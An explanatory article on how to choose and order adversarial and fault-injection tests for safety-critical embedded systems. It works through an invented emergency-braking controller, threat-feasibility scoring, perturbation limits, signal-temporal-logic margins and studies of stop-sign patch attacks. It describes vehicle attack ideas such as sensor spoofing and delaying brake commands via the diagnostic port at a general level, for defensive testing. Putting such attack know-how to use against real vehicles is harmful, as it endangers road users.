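# Choosing which adversarial inputs to test first in safety-critical embedded systems

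## What is being tested, and why every input cannot be

Test prioritisation means deciding which tests to run first when there isn't time to run them all. It is important for embedded safety systems because their failure can injure people. These systems are computers built into a device to read its sensors and drive its actuators. Examples include the controllers that operate a car's emergency brake, move an airliner's elevators, or lower a crossing gate before a train arrives. Maleki and Sangchoolie (2021), of the Swedish research institute RISE, describe vehicle electronics as increasingly exposed to both faults and cyberattacks. They recommend testing by injection, which means deliberately introducing faults or attacks into the system and observing how it responds.

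A perturbation is a deliberate change to an input, such as a range reading made 2 m too long, a message delayed by a tenth of a second or an altered camera image. An adversarial input is one that somebody chose because they expect it to cause a failure. There doesn't have to be a real attacker. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2020) uses "adversary" for whatever picks the disturbances that push a system towards breaking a safety property. In the methods it surveys, the adversary is an algorithm.

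Failure here means failure of the whole device. A camera that misses a pedestrian has made a component-level error, a wrong output from one part, and if the car then hits the pedestrian, that is a system-level failure, a breach of a safety requirement. Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues give the standard vocabulary in *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing*. A fault is the cause, an error is the wrong state it produces inside the system, and a failure occurs when the system delivers incorrect service. Many errors never cause a failure. A redundant part may mask the wrong value, or the software may overwrite it before anything uses it. *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?* (2023) reports that none of the representative earlier attacks it re-tested caused a collision or a traffic violation when the whole driving system was running.

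These systems are awkward to test because they run in a closed loop, meaning that their outputs change their inputs. When the brakes come on, the car slows, which changes the next range reading. If a tester replays a recorded drive to the controller, the obstacle keeps approaching at the recorded pace whatever the controller does, so the replay can expose a wrong command but cannot show whether the car would have stopped. The loop can also run through other vehicles. *Attack Injection to Vehicle Reactions* (Gaber, Wahid and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulation in which one car reacted to a falsified radio message and then sent a genuine message about its new movement, which changed the behaviour of a second car. A tester who inspected only the falsified message and its receiver would have missed the effect on the second car.

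### A braking controller with 3 metres to spare

The car in this example is invented, as are its numbers, which keep the arithmetic easy. It travels at 20 m/s (72 km/h) towards a stopped obstacle. Its brakes take 0.3 s to act and then slow it at 8 m/s². The controller brakes when the measured range, in metres, falls to

0.3v + v²/16 + 3

where v is the measured speed in m/s. The car covers 0.3v during the delay. Its braking distance is v²/(2 × 8), which gives the v²/16. The last 3 m are a reserve.

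At 20 m/s the three terms are 6, 25 and 3 m, so the controller triggers at 34 m. The car needs 6 + 25 = 31 m to stop, so it stops 3 m from the obstacle. This gap is the safety margin, which measures how far a run was from failure. A margin of zero or less counts as failure, and the size of a negative margin is the extra distance the car would have needed to stop.

Now suppose the range sensor reads 2 m too long. The controller triggers braking at a reading of 34 m, when the obstacle is 32 m away, and the car stops with 1 m to spare. Suppose instead that the sensor is accurate but the brake command arrives 0.1 s late. The car travels another 2 m before it starts to slow, so it needs 33 m to stop and again has 1 m to spare. A tester who tried each perturbation on its own would record two passes. With both perturbations, the car has 32 m of road but needs 33 m, so the margin is −1 m and the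 car hits the obstacle at 4 m/s.

This case is simple enough to work out on paper. Real controllers contain software that no three-term formula describes, often including parts trained by machine learning, so the tester has to run them to see how they respond to an input.

### Attackers, weather and broken parts

A range reading can be wrong because of malicious interference, such as a laser aimed at the sensor to create an object that is not there. It can also be wrong because of a natural disturbance, such as heavy rain scattering the signal, or an internal fault, such as a loose connector inside the car. Avižienis and colleagues sort faults into 31 likely combinations of properties such as origin, intent and persistence, but the physical effects still overlap. In one of their examples, an intruder heats a memory chip with a hairdryer, hoping that the resulting errors will open a security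 hole. A failed cooling fan could also cause memory errors.

The sorting can be hard in practice. On 30 October 2025, a JetBlue Airbus A320 was cruising at 35,000 feet when its nose dropped without any command from the crew. Daniels (2026), in *Are software upsets really a cosmic mystery?*, counts 22 people with minor injuries. Airbus (2025) concluded that intense solar radiation may corrupt data critical to the flight controls. According to STCE's *Single Event Upset*, an article from a Belgian space-weather centre, a cosmic ray is the more likely cause, since the Sun was not producing a burst of energetic protons that day. Under either explanation, a particle from outside the aircraft is suspected to have flipped a bit inside a flight-control computer and so made the aircraft pitch down, but the American investigation was still open when Daniels wrote in May 2026. Daniels guesses that a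 recent software release had added a function without enough cross-checking. If he is right, a natural particle exposed an internal weakness, which a tester could have looked for by flipping the bit deliberately.

One test method can serve all three kinds of cause because testers look for the weakness inside the system, and the controller receives the same wrong number whoever or whatever produced it. An outside disturbance does harm only if it meets such a weakness. Avižienis and colleagues make this point by comparing an intrusion attempt to a physical disturbance that gets in through missing shielding.

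Two simulation tools rely on this. *ComFASE* (Malik, Maleki and colleagues, 2022) disrupts the radio messages that a line of automated vehicles uses to keep its spacing. It raises the simulator's existing setting for radio signal delay by up to 3 seconds to imitate an attacker who holds messages back, and to 60 seconds, the length of the whole simulation, to imitate one who jams the channel completely. *Injecting Hallucinations in Autonomous Vehicles* (Nascimento, Shimanuki and colleagues, 2025) bypasses the sensors and alters what the perception software passes to the driving software, by deleting an object, inventing one, shifting its position or delivering it late. The study simulated 18,356 crossings of a junction, 9,661 of them with such a distortion, and recorded collisions and the smallest distance to the nearest vehicle, which served as the safety margin. Five of the six distortions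 significantly raised the odds of a collision. The sixth, a linear drift in position, brought the vehicles closer together without a significant rise in collisions. A missed detection in the simulation could stand for a spoofed sensor, a dirty lens or a damaged chip.

The cause of a failure still matters after the failure is found. Engineers can estimate from records how often it rains, but an attacker picks the worst moment, so a low natural frequency is little reassurance against an attack. Corso and colleagues therefore treat finding any failure, finding the most likely failure and estimating the probability of failure as separate tasks. The second and third need a model of how often each disturbance occurs, which injection alone does not provide.

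### Where the test runs

In a software simulation, both the controller and its surroundings are programs. Simulation is cheap and repeatable, but its results are only as good as its models. Malik and colleagues, for example, acknowledge that their radio model contained no security mechanisms, so their experiments could not evaluate any.

A hardware-in-the-loop test runs the real embedded computer against simulated or replayed surroundings. *Single and Multi-objective Test Cases Prioritization for Self-driving Cars in Virtual Environments* (2021) describes the usual arrangement, in which real-time computers generate the physical signals that the controller would receive from its sensors. Airbus used a similar setup after the A320 incident, with a simulator coupled to real flight computers and hydraulic parts. STCE reports that these tests ruled out every explanation except radiation.

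A whole-device test drives the complete car on a track or flies the complete aircraft. It is the most realistic kind of test, but it is slow, expensive and sometimes dangerous.

*An Empirical Evaluation of White-box and Black-box Test Case Prioritization Techniques* (2025) notes that tests run on hardware can also damage the equipment, so their order matters for reasons beyond time. It cites suites of 50 to 150 test cases for a satellite system as typical of industry.

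### 244 million combinations

Suppose that the invented braking controller has twelve inputs that a tester can perturb, among them the range reading, the speed reading and the delay on the brake command. Allow each input five levels. Testing one input at a time would take 60 runs, which is easy, but the late command and the long range reading have already shown what such a plan misses. Testing every combination takes

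5¹² = 244,140,625 runs.

Running every combination on hardware, at one minute each, would take about 464 years of continuous testing. A budget of 300 hardware runs, also an invented figure, would cover roughly one combination in 814,000.

In *Black-box System Testing of Real-Time Embedded Systems Using Random and Search-based Testing*, Arcuri, Iqbal and Briand represent a test case as a list of values and note that the number of possible tests is the product of the number of options for each value. They add that a single test of an industrial system may last several seconds or minutes.

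Even with a faster simulation, at one second per run, the same 244 million combinations would take one machine nearly eight years. A thousand machines could finish in three days, which might be worth doing for a grid this coarse. But the grid holds each perturbation fixed for the whole run. If each input could change just once partway through, to any of its five levels, it would need two values instead of one, and the count would rise to 5²⁴, or about 6 × 10¹⁶.

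How inputs change over time also matters in practice. On Qantas Flight 72 in 2008, an Airbus A330 pitched down violently over the Indian Ocean, injuring more than 100 people. One of its sensor units had been sending occasional false spikes in the angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the air. According to STCE, two spikes about 1.2 seconds apart led the flight computers to respond as if the aircraft were stalling. A test campaign that injected one spike per run would not have included that pair, however many runs it made.

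Arcuri and colleagues face the same difficulty. Each uncertain event in their simulated environment draws its values from a short list, whose length the tester must choose. If the list is too short, some sequences that lead to failure cannot occur in any test, but if it is too long, the search has too many numbers to handle. Formica, Fan and Menghi (2022), in *Search-based Software Testing Driven by Automatically Generated and Manually Defined Fitness Functions*, describe a changing signal by its value at a few chosen moments and fill in the rest with a smooth curve. For a model of a car's automatic transmission, they use seven such points for the throttle and three for the brake. Allowing only five levels at each point would give 9,765,625 combinations for the two pedals, and because the values are real numbers, the actual number of combinations is infinite.

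Formal verification can in principle prove that a system has no failures, because it reasons mathematically about every possible execution. Corso and colleagues observe that, for the same reason, it often has difficulty scaling to large systems. They also note that safety testing tends to come late, when the system is mature and its remaining failures may be extremely rare. A tester who picks combinations at random could then use the whole test budget without finding a failure.

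### Choosing an order

So the tester must choose which inputs to test first. *Test Case Prioritization for DNNs via Neural Collapse Instability* (2026) gives the usual aim for neural networks, which is to rank candidate tests so that faulty inputs are found as early as possible. For an embedded safety system, it works better to rank tests by how much each is expected to reveal about system-level failure.

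The two aims usually agree, but they part at the extremes. If the range sensor in the braking example read 20 m too long, the car would start braking 14 m from an obstacle that it needs 31 m to avoid. A collision is certain, and a hardware run spent on confirming it would teach almost nothing. A reading 10 cm too long is just as uninformative in the other direction. The useful runs lie where the result is in doubt. Information theory puts a number on this. If a run has probability p of failing, its pass-or-fail result carries on average

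−p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

bits of information. A run with an even chance of failing carries one bit, and a run with a 1% or a 99% chance carries about 0.08. The formula is only a rough guide, because a run also teaches something about its neighbours, and because a collision at 15 m/s deserves more attention than one at walking pace. Nobody knows p in advance, either. Estimating it takes runs of its own, and those come out of the same budget.

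A poor test order would only delay finding a failure if the tester could run every input, but with 300 runs it can cause the tester to miss the failure entirely. For example, a ranking might reasonably put a delayed brake command near the bottom because the delay alone still leaves a metre to spare. The campaign would then spend its runs on higher-ranked inputs, never pair the late command with a range reading that is too long, and end without a collision. *SoK* (2026), a survey of fuzzing for computer chips (testing them with large numbers of generated inputs), describes how a test can be reachable in principle but irrelevant in practice because the budget runs out before the violation appears. The tool that Formica and colleagues built returns "no failure found" when its time expires, whether the controller is safe or its failing combination was next in the queue.

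## Setting the budget, the permitted perturbations and the failure definition

Before the first run, the tester has to decide how much of the budget each run uses, which outcomes count as failures, and which inputs the tests may disturb and by how much. The tester should record these decisions in a dated plan, because they are much harder to make fairly once results start to arrive.

### Where the 20 minutes go

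The earlier figure of 464 years allowed one minute for each hardware run. A braking event lasts only a few seconds, so a minute covers the execution comfortably, but the test bench stays occupied for much longer. In the invented campaign, a run takes 5 minutes to set up, 4 to start the controller and bring the simulated car up to speed, 1 to execute, 4 to reset and 6 to analyse. The total is 20 minutes. The laboratory has 100 hours, so the budget is

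100 × 60 / 20 = 300 runs.

Execution takes only 5% of the total time. Halving the length of the driving scenario would allow 7 more runs, while a script that cut the analysis from 6 minutes to 1 would allow 100 more. Analysis time counts toward the total as long as the tester needs one result to choose the next run.

Repetition can use up the budget quickly. Real hardware rarely behaves identically twice, because message timing varies a little from run to run. If the tester runs every condition three times, each condition takes an hour and the 300 runs cover 100 conditions.

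*Toward Generating Sufficiently Valid Test Case Results* (2021) also counts preparation and follow-up time when it compares places to run a test. In its example, experts give a hardware-in-the-loop bench a cost score of 3 and a test vehicle a score of 8, partly because the vehicle needs much more preparation. Buying a second bench may not double the testing budget. *Time-aware Test Case Execution Scheduling for Cyber-Physical Systems* (2019) points out that scarce shared equipment, such as a costly measuring instrument, limits how many tests can run in parallel.

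The figure of 300 is also an estimate. *Test Schedule Generation for Acceptance Testing of Mission-Critical Satellite Systems* (2025) describes an earlier scheduling method that accounts for the time budget, uncertainty and the risk that a sequence of tests damages the hardware. In the invented campaign, an average run of 22 minutes would reduce the budget to 272 runs, and eight hours of repairs would remove another 22 runs.

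### From hazards to failures

Testers can use hazard analysis to decide which failures to look for. One widely used method is System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA). *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* (2025) lists its four steps: define the purpose, model who controls what, identify the unsafe control actions, and work out the scenarios that could lead to them. STPA is based on the assumption that accidents can come from unsafe interactions between parts even when no part has failed, as with the late brake command and the long range reading.

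In *STPA-driven Multilevel Runtime Monitoring for In-time Hazard Detection*, Gautham, Bakirtzis and colleagues (2022) apply STPA to an emergency-braking controller. They find that braking is unsafe if it is missing, too weak, late or too short, or if no collision is imminent. It is also unsafe if the speed controller does not receive the message that the brakes are on, because it may then keep applying the throttle. They trace the causes to bad data, faulty processing and problems on the communication path. A tester can imitate bad data with a range offset and communication problems with a delay.

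The safety margin in the braking example covers braking that is missing, weak, late or short, because each leaves the car closer to the obstacle. It does not cover needless braking. A car that brakes hard on an empty motorway would pass because it hits nothing, although the car behind might hit it. The invented campaign covers only collisions with the obstacle, so a real plan would need a second failure definition, such as any braking harder than 2 m/s² with no obstacle within 60 m.

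Counting a margin of zero as failure matches the US rule on automatic emergency braking, which the road-safety regulator NHTSA issued in 2024. The car must not touch the lead vehicle in any of the rule's tests (AftermarketNews, *NHTSA Issues New Standard for Automatic Emergency Braking*). The compliance deadline is September 2029, but *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127* (Harris, Cheatum and Brown, 2026) reports that the rule's timing and final form are uncertain.

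The failure definition also has to specify the operating conditions. Gautham and colleagues note that braking that comes in time on a dry road may come too late on snow. The plan for the invented car therefore specifies a speed of 20 m/s, a dry road and a stopped obstacle, and requires the car to pass without any perturbation. If it fails that run, later failures cannot be attributed to the perturbations.

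### From threats to inputs

Threat analysis identifies the inputs that an attacker can reach. Under ISO/SAE 21434, the relevant standard for road vehicles, analysts list what an attacker might compromise, trace the possible attack paths and rate each path's feasibility from very low to high. *Automotive Hardware Attacks* (Breier and Hou, 2026) examines the standard's three example methods for that rating. The most detailed method adds up points for the time, expertise, inside knowledge, access and equipment that an attack requires. A total of up to 13 means high feasibility, 14 to 19 medium, 20 to 24 low, and 25 or more very low.

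A hypothetical attack uses a device that plugs into the car's diagnostic port and holds back the brake command. Up to a month of work scores 4 points, a proficient attacker 3, public knowledge 0, moderate access 4 and specialised equipment 4. The total is 15, which gives a medium rating. If somebody then publishes the method, the next attacker may need only a week, which scores 1. That lowers the total to 12 and raises the rating to high, although nothing in the car has changed.

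For a tester, the two simpler methods have a worse problem than this sensitivity, which Breier and Hou criticise. Both rate every attack that needs physical access as very low, however weak the device is. An open debug port that exposes a key shared by a whole fleet gets the same rating as a key inside an evaluated secure chip. Yet seven of the ten published attacks on car components that Breier and Hou reviewed included a debug, programming, boot, diagnostic or update mechanism. A tester relying on the simpler ratings could easily leave the diagnostic-port device off the list.

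In *SaSeVAL*, Wolschke, Sangchoolie and colleagues (2021) combine the two kinds of analysis. For each combination of safety goal and attack type, they look for possible attacks and record each one's starting situation, the defences that should respond, and the signs that it has succeeded or failed. They described 23 attacks on an automated car approaching roadworks, including flooding its receiver with messages and replaying genuine warnings from a different location.

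Software can help draw up the list. In *Automating Function-Level TARA for Automotive Full-Lifecycle Security*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) use large language models to generate attack paths from a description of a vehicle's components. In four automotive projects, their tool identified 11 critical paths that penetration tests then verified. Testers still need to run those tests, because a generated attack path may not work on the device.

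### Severity, ease or both

The candidates now need a provisional order, which can draw on severity ratings from safety engineering and ease of attack from security testing. ISO 26262, the functional-safety standard for road vehicles, combines severity with how often the situation arises and how well a driver could control it to give a level from A to D. Wolschke and colleagues suggest that a higher level may justify more testing. *A Model-Driven Methodology for Automotive Cybersecurity Test Case Generation* (2021) starts with the lowest-cost attack and works through all those below a set cost. The system passes if none of them succeeds.

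ISO/SAE 21434 combines impact and feasibility into a risk value from 1 to 5. *Integrating of Attack Patterns and Threat Modeling to Support Security Analysis* (2026) notes that the impact criteria derive from ISO 26262. The attacks in the table below are invented, but their risk values follow the example matrix that Breier and Hou use and the worked cases in *Security Engineering for ISO 21434* (2020).

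| Invented attack | Impact | Feasibility | Risk value | Place by severity | Place by ease | Place by both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open the control unit and forge a command that cancels braking | Severe | Very low | 2 | 1 | 3 | 2 (tied) |
| Delay the brake command through the diagnostic port, using a published method | Major | High | 4 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Create a false echo that causes brief, needless braking | Moderate | Medium | 2 | 3 | 2 | 2 (tied) |

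Ranking by severity alone puts the least practical attack first. It also does little to separate the candidates in a braking system, where most end in a collision and get the same rating. Ranking by ease alone puts a nuisance ahead of a complete loss of braking. The combined value is the best of the three for a first list, but it is only as reliable as the feasibility rating. The diagnostic-port attack would fall from 4 to 1 under the simpler methods.

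The combined risk value has two gaps. Natural disturbances such as heavy rain have no attack feasibility, so the tester has to rate them by how often they occur. Each rating also covers only one attack path or hazard, so a dangerous pair of mild perturbations gets no rating unless somebody thinks to list it. The tester should therefore use the risk value to choose which perturbations to list, then order them by their measured effects.

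### How far to push each input

A perturbation limit is the largest change that the plan allows to an input. For the hypothetical range sensor, the data sheet specifies an accuracy of 0.5 m, but road recordings show errors of up to 1.6 m in heavy spray. The controller checks each reading against a camera estimate and discards it if the two differ by more than 2 m. The right limit is 2 m, because an attacker who knows about the check can keep the altered readings just within that threshold.

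Physics limits how the error can change over time. At 20 m/s, the range to a stopped obstacle falls by 1 m every 0.05 s. Rain would not shift the reading by 10 m between consecutive messages, but a laser aimed at the sensor might. The plan should therefore limit the rate and duration of an offset as well as its size, with separate limits for weather and attacks if necessary.

The brake command needs a limit too. Suppose that the brake unit switches to a backup line after 0.1 s without a message, which makes 0.1 s the longest useful delay. With a range offset of b metres and a delay of d seconds, the margin at 20 m/s is

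3 − b − 20d metres.

With both perturbations at their limits, the margin is −1 m, as before. If the tester had taken the range limit from the data sheet, the worst possible margin would be 3 − 0.5 − 2 = 0.5 m. No combination of these two perturbations could then cause a collision, and the tester would not find the weakness even with an unlimited budget.

For more complicated disturbances, the sensor's specification determines several parameters. In *Real-World Perturbation Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems*, Lambertenghi, Weil and Stocco (2026) adapted existing weather effects to their car's laser scanner by changing the number of beams, field of view, angular resolution and range.

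### A library of graded perturbations

Testers often use a ready-made library to perturb camera images, because an image has no single number to offset. PerturbationDrive, an open-source example, alters each camera frame as it passes from a driving simulator to the software under test. *Benchmarking Image Perturbations for Testing Automated Driving Assistance Systems* (Lambertenghi, Leonhard and Stocco, 2025) presents the first version, which followed a literature review that identified 38 kinds of perturbation. *PerturbationDrive* (Leonhard, Lambertenghi and Stocco, 2026) describes the newer version, which adds moving effects such as raindrops sliding down the lens. It can also confine a change to the parts of the image on which the neural network relies most.

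Each perturbation has five grades of severity. For still effects such as blur or fog, three people independently increased the strength until they could no longer tell from the image how to drive. The top grade is just below that point, and the others divide the remaining range evenly. This is a sensible limit for testing how well the software drives, but it excludes a camera covered in mud, where the test should be whether the car notices and stops safely.

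The grades describe the strength of an effect, which is a poor guide to its danger. In the 2025 study, a lane-keeping system completed 30% of its drives under simulated snow in one simulator and 96% in another. Leonhard and colleagues ran 2,450 simulated scenarios to rank the perturbations by effect. On the invented hardware bench, the same number of runs would take about 817 hours, more than eight times the budget.

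The order in which the tester tries the grades also affects the number of runs. PerturbationDrive's simplest procedure for simulated driving starts with a low grade and increases it until the system fails, so a harmless perturbation takes five runs. Starting with the highest grade would rule it out in one run, if the tester is willing to assume that a perturbation that is harmless at full strength is also harmless when weaker.

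### Mistakes that show in the data

Limits that are too wide produce failures almost everywhere, even at the lowest grade. To avoid irrelevant failures, Lambertenghi and colleagues left some transformations out of their 2025 study, including rotations that could turn the road upside down. Limits that are too narrow leave every margin close to the unperturbed value.

When a check rejects an input before it reaches the controller, the system looks more robust than it is. In the invented car, the margin falls from 3 m to 1 m as the range offset grows to 2 m. At 2.5 m, the controller discards the reading, relies on the camera and stops with the full 3 m margin. A sudden return to the unperturbed result strongly suggests rejection, and the system may also log the event or reduce its functions. Wolschke and colleagues advise testers to find out what stopped the attack and whether an attacker could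 get around it. The simplest precaution is to record both the value the tester injected and the value the controller used. A rejected run tests the check, so it should not count as a pass for the controller.

Slow injection can make a harmless perturbation look dangerous. At 30 frames per second, the injector, the software that alters the images, has 33.3 ms for each one. Lambertenghi and colleagues excluded zoom blur because it took 95.6 ms, and they warn that such delays cause failures unrelated to the system's robustness. The 2026 study measured the delays on a real car. At 20 m/s, that delay uses up 1.9 m of the invented car's 3 m margin. If failures correlate more closely with processing time than with severity, the injector is the likely cause. The tester can confirm this by running the injector without altering the images and checking whether the margin falls below 3 m.

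The last mistake is to change the limits after seeing the results. Suppose the invented car crashes with a 2 m offset and a 0.1 s delay, and the team then decides that the proper limit was the data sheet's 0.5 m. This excludes the crash and leaves only passes. In the records, the excluded runs will include those with the smallest margins. A team that needs failures can instead widen the limits, and the failures will then lie just outside the original ones. Some changes are legitimate, for example if the bench shows that the plausibility check acts at 2.5 m rather than 2 m. The team should then date the change, give the reason and report the results under both limits. PerturbationDrive records the parameters and random seeds of its tests, which would let a reviewer compare each run with the plan in force at the time.

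## Measuring a perturbation's effect on the whole system

Pass-or-fail results are a poor basis for ranking perturbations. The hypothetical car passes with no perturbation, with the range offset alone, and with the late brake command alone. Only the safety margin shows that both inputs matter.

### Turning a requirement into a number

For one car and one obstacle, the safety margin is the remaining gap between them. Most requirements involve several quantities and specify when something must happen. Signal temporal logic (STL) is a formal notation for such requirements. A signal is any quantity recorded over time, such as speed. STL includes rules for calculating a single number, called robustness, from a requirement and the recorded signals. Robustness can serve as the safety margin.

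The simplest requirement compares a signal with a threshold. Its number is the distance between them, which is negative when the signal violates the requirement. Zhang, Hasuo and Arcaini (2019), in *Multi-Armed Bandits for Boolean Connectives in Hybrid System Falsification (Extended Version)*, use the example of a car that must stay below 120 km/h for 30 seconds. At 110 km/h the number is 10, and at 125 km/h it is −5. *Satisfiability Modulo Theories for Robust Synthesis of Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (2026) gives four rules for building larger requirements from such comparisons, in both a yes-or-no and a numerical form.

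| Requirement | True if | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Always A, during some period | A is true at every moment | Minimum of A's number over the period |
| Eventually A, during some period | A is true at some moment | Maximum of A's number over the period |
| A and B | Both are true | Minimum of the two numbers |
| A or B | At least one is true | Maximum of the two numbers |

The braking example needs three of the four. Its collision requirement is that the gap always stays above zero. The plan also needed a rule against needless braking: at every moment, either an obstacle is within 60 m or the car is slowing at less than 2 m/s². The table below shows the unperturbed car from 100 m away until it stops.

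| Time from trigger (s) | Gap (m) | Deceleration (m/s²) | Larger of 60 − gap and 2 − deceleration |
|---|---|---|---|
| −3.3 | 100 | 0 | 2 |
| 0 | 34 | 0 | 26 |
| 0.3 | 28 | 8 | 32 |
| 1.3 | 12 | 8 | 48 |
| 2.3 | 4 | 8 | 56 |
| 2.8 | 3 | 0 | 57 |

The collision margin is the smallest gap, 3. The margin for needless braking is the smallest value in the last column, 2. The car must meet both requirements, so the combined number is 2, the smaller of the two.

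"Eventually" suits deadlines. Suppose the car must be slowing at more than 6 m/s² at some moment in the first 0.5 s after the trigger. The number is the largest deceleration in that half-second minus 6, which is 8 − 6 = 2. If the brake command arrives 0.1 s late, the brakes still act in time and the number is still 2. With a delay of 0.3 s, it would drop to −6. The number doesn't shrink as braking gets closer to the deadline, so it is a bad measure for ranking delays. Zhang and colleagues mention alternatives that measure time, such as how long before the deadline the event occurs. On that measure, the 0.1 s delay would halve the margin, from 0.2 s to 0.1 s.

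The measurement also depends on how the signals are recorded. A test bench logs samples, so "always" is computed as the smallest value among them, as in the worked example in *Model Predictive Control for Signal Temporal Logic Specification* (2017). A car at 20 m/s covers 2 m between samples taken 0.1 s apart, so a near miss with a crossing vehicle can fall between two samples.

If the simulator halts at contact, every collision scores 0, whether the car hits at 4 m/s or 15 m/s. To tell these collisions apart, the simulator can let the car continue through the obstacle, or the tester can use the impact speed to calculate how much more distance the car needed to stop. For the invented car that distance is v²/16, which gives 1 m at 4 m/s and about 14 m at 15 m/s.

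### Zero, and numbers in different units

A positive number means that the system meets the requirement, and a negative number means that it doesn't. *Average-based Robustness for Continuous-Time Signal Temporal Logic* (2019) states this as a theorem, which leaves out zero because "the gap is above 0" and "the gap is at least 0" produce the same number. When the car just touches the obstacle, that number is 0, but only "the gap is at least 0" is true. Since zero doesn't show whether the requirement holds, the test plan has to specify how to count it. The plan for the invented car counts it as a failure.

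A more serious fault of the combined number of 2 in the braking example is that it comes from comparing quantities in different units, 3 metres and 2 metres per second squared. A range offset of 1 m reduces the collision margin from 3 m to 2 m, but the combined number stays at 2, so a tester who ranked inputs by it would conclude that the offset has no effect.

Zhang and colleagues call this the scale problem. In one of their examples, a car's speed must exceed 20 km/h whenever its engine turns faster than 4,000 revolutions per minute. The engine term can run into the thousands, while the speed term is in the tens, so the engine term can hide any change in speed. Measuring engine speed in revolutions per hour would make the engine term 60 times larger without changing the car.

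In *Quantitative Monitoring of Signal First-Order Logic*, Chalupa, Henzinger and colleagues (2026) suggest dividing each quantity by a known operating bound so that the units cancel. In the braking example, the tester could divide distances by the 3 m reserve and decelerations by the 2 m/s² limit. Both requirements then score 1 in the unperturbed run, and the 1 m offset lowers the combined number to 0.67. Choosing the divisors still takes judgement, and a different choice could hide something else. It is safer to record a separate margin for each requirement and rank the inputs by each margin in turn.

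### Stop signs that the car still obeyed

Measuring a margin takes a complete closed-loop run. The error of one component is much easier to measure, because the tester can feed perturbed recordings to the perception software and count the objects it misses. If those errors predicted the margins, the tester could rank perturbations without using the bench.

The best-known evidence against this is the 2023 stop-sign study *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?* by Ningfei Wang and colleagues. They reproduced three published attacks that use printed patterns to hide a stop sign from a car's camera, and tested them on four object detectors. They filmed full-size printed signs from 45 m down to 4 m and measured how often each detector missed the sign at each distance. They then ran a simulated car with tracking, planning and control software, and removed the sign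 from its detections at those rates.

The most effective attack hid the sign in 71.2% of cases on average, while the others ranged from 5.2% to 53.3%. The researchers made ten runs for each combination of attack, detector and speed (25, 30 and 35 mph) and report that the car never ran a stop sign.

Tracking explains much of the difference. A tracker keeps a record of each object and deletes the record only after the detector has missed the object for several consecutive frames. One setting in the study, from the driving software Baidu Apollo, requires six misses. If a detector misses the sign in 70% of frames at random, the chance that it misses six given frames in a row is 0.7⁶, or about 12%.

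The distance at which the misses occur also matters. At 30 mph, the simulated car needed about 15 m to stop. Under one attack, the system still detected the sign in 90.4% of frames between 15 and 20 m, so it was already tracking the sign when the car had to brake.

The 71.2% component score is also less impressive than it looks. It is a plain average over nine distance bands, and more than half of it comes from the five bands beyond 20 m, where the detector never found the unaltered sign either. Between 5 and 20 m, which the study treats as the critical range for this attack, the success rate was 33.1%.

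Wang and colleagues then redesigned the attacks around the whole system. Earlier designers had optimised their patterns for a broad range of apparent sign sizes, treating all sizes as equally likely. When a car approaches at constant speed, the sign appears small for a long time and large only briefly, so the redesign weights each size s in proportion to 1/s². It also focuses on distances between the point where the detector normally starts detecting the sign and the point where the car can no longer stop in time.

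The redesign raised the rate of violations by about 70 percentage points on average. For the attack on the YOLO v5 detector, the component success rate rose from 41.0% to 62.3%, and violations at 35 mph rose from none to all ten runs. A tester who compared only component scores would still have ranked this attack below a harmless one that scored 71.2%.

The study does not show that component attacks are generally harmless. The original attack on YOLO v5 caused no violations when the car could brake at 6 m/s², but at 3.4 m/s² it caused violations in 20% or 50% of runs, depending on the tracker settings. Without any redesign, an older attack that uses a patterned T-shirt to hide a pedestrian led to collisions in about 47% of runs. Ten runs without a violation are also consistent with a true violation rate of up to about 26%, at 95% confidence. The later comparison omits the higher speeds for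 two of the detectors and includes only cases in which the car always obeyed an unaltered sign, so its results of zero violations are best supported at 25 mph.

Commercial cars may keep a detection in memory for longer than the simulated car did. *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (2024) found that commercial systems commonly store a detected sign until the car has passed it. To hide a sign, an attacker must therefore succeed whenever the system could detect it. The same memory could help an attacker who creates a false sign, because a brief detection may be enough. A tester cannot predict either effect from the error rate per frame alone.

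### Small errors that end in a crash

Component tests overstated the danger in the stop-sign results, but other studies found that they can also understate it. *On Offline Evaluation of Vision-based Driving Models* (2018) describes two neural networks that steered about equally well on recorded data. In a driving simulator, one completed most of its trials and the other crashed in all of them. The crashing network had made one large error in a turn, which was not apparent from its average error.

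*EPSM* (2025) gives a similar example for object detection. A car approaching a junction fails to detect a vehicle coming from the left and is about to collide with it. The F1 score, a standard measure that combines missed objects with false alarms, stays between 0.76 and 0.93 because the software detects everything else well. A safety score that accounts for the shrinking distance falls from 0.74 to 0.04 within 28 frames.

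*Comparing Offline and Online Testing of Deep Neural Networks* (2019) found that every large error a steering network made on recorded data corresponded to a severe safety violation in closed-loop simulation, but many violations occurred without such an error. Small errors accumulate only when the car acts on them. If this pattern held generally, a bad component result would reliably indicate danger, and only good results would need checking in the whole system.

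### 72 perturbations, tested three ways

The most direct comparison so far is the 2026 study by Lambertenghi and colleagues, which tested 72 perturbations at three levels, the last on a real Volkswagen Passat. Forty-one of the perturbations altered camera images (some of the study's totals count 42), and the other 31 altered the output of a LiDAR, a laser scanner that records its surroundings as a cloud of points.

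The study used two driving systems. The camera system is a single neural network that turns images directly into steering commands. The LiDAR system groups the sensor's points into objects, then plans a path and follows it with separate software.

At the first level, the researchers perturbed a recording of a 128-second drive and measured how far the outputs moved from the unperturbed ones. For the camera, they measured the squared error in steering, and for the LiDAR, the share of objects the software still detected. They ran 298 tests to cover every grade of every perturbation. On the hypothetical bench, that many runs would use almost the entire budget.

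The next level was a hardware-in-the-loop test with replayed data. The car's computers received the recording while the injector altered it, and the researchers measured how long each perturbation took. They excluded perturbations that took longer than 33 ms for the camera or 200 ms for the LiDAR. Each limit is roughly the sensor's interval between frames, which is longer for the LiDAR because it produces only 5 point clouds per second.

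The cut-offs removed 5 camera and 11 LiDAR perturbations. Two detailed snow models took an average of 22 and 36 seconds per point cloud, and both were among the three most damaging LiDAR perturbations at the first level. The car was not tested on the road with either model, so it is unknown whether it would have coped. Simpler approximations of snow, rain and fog ran in under 2 ms on average, and each caused failures.

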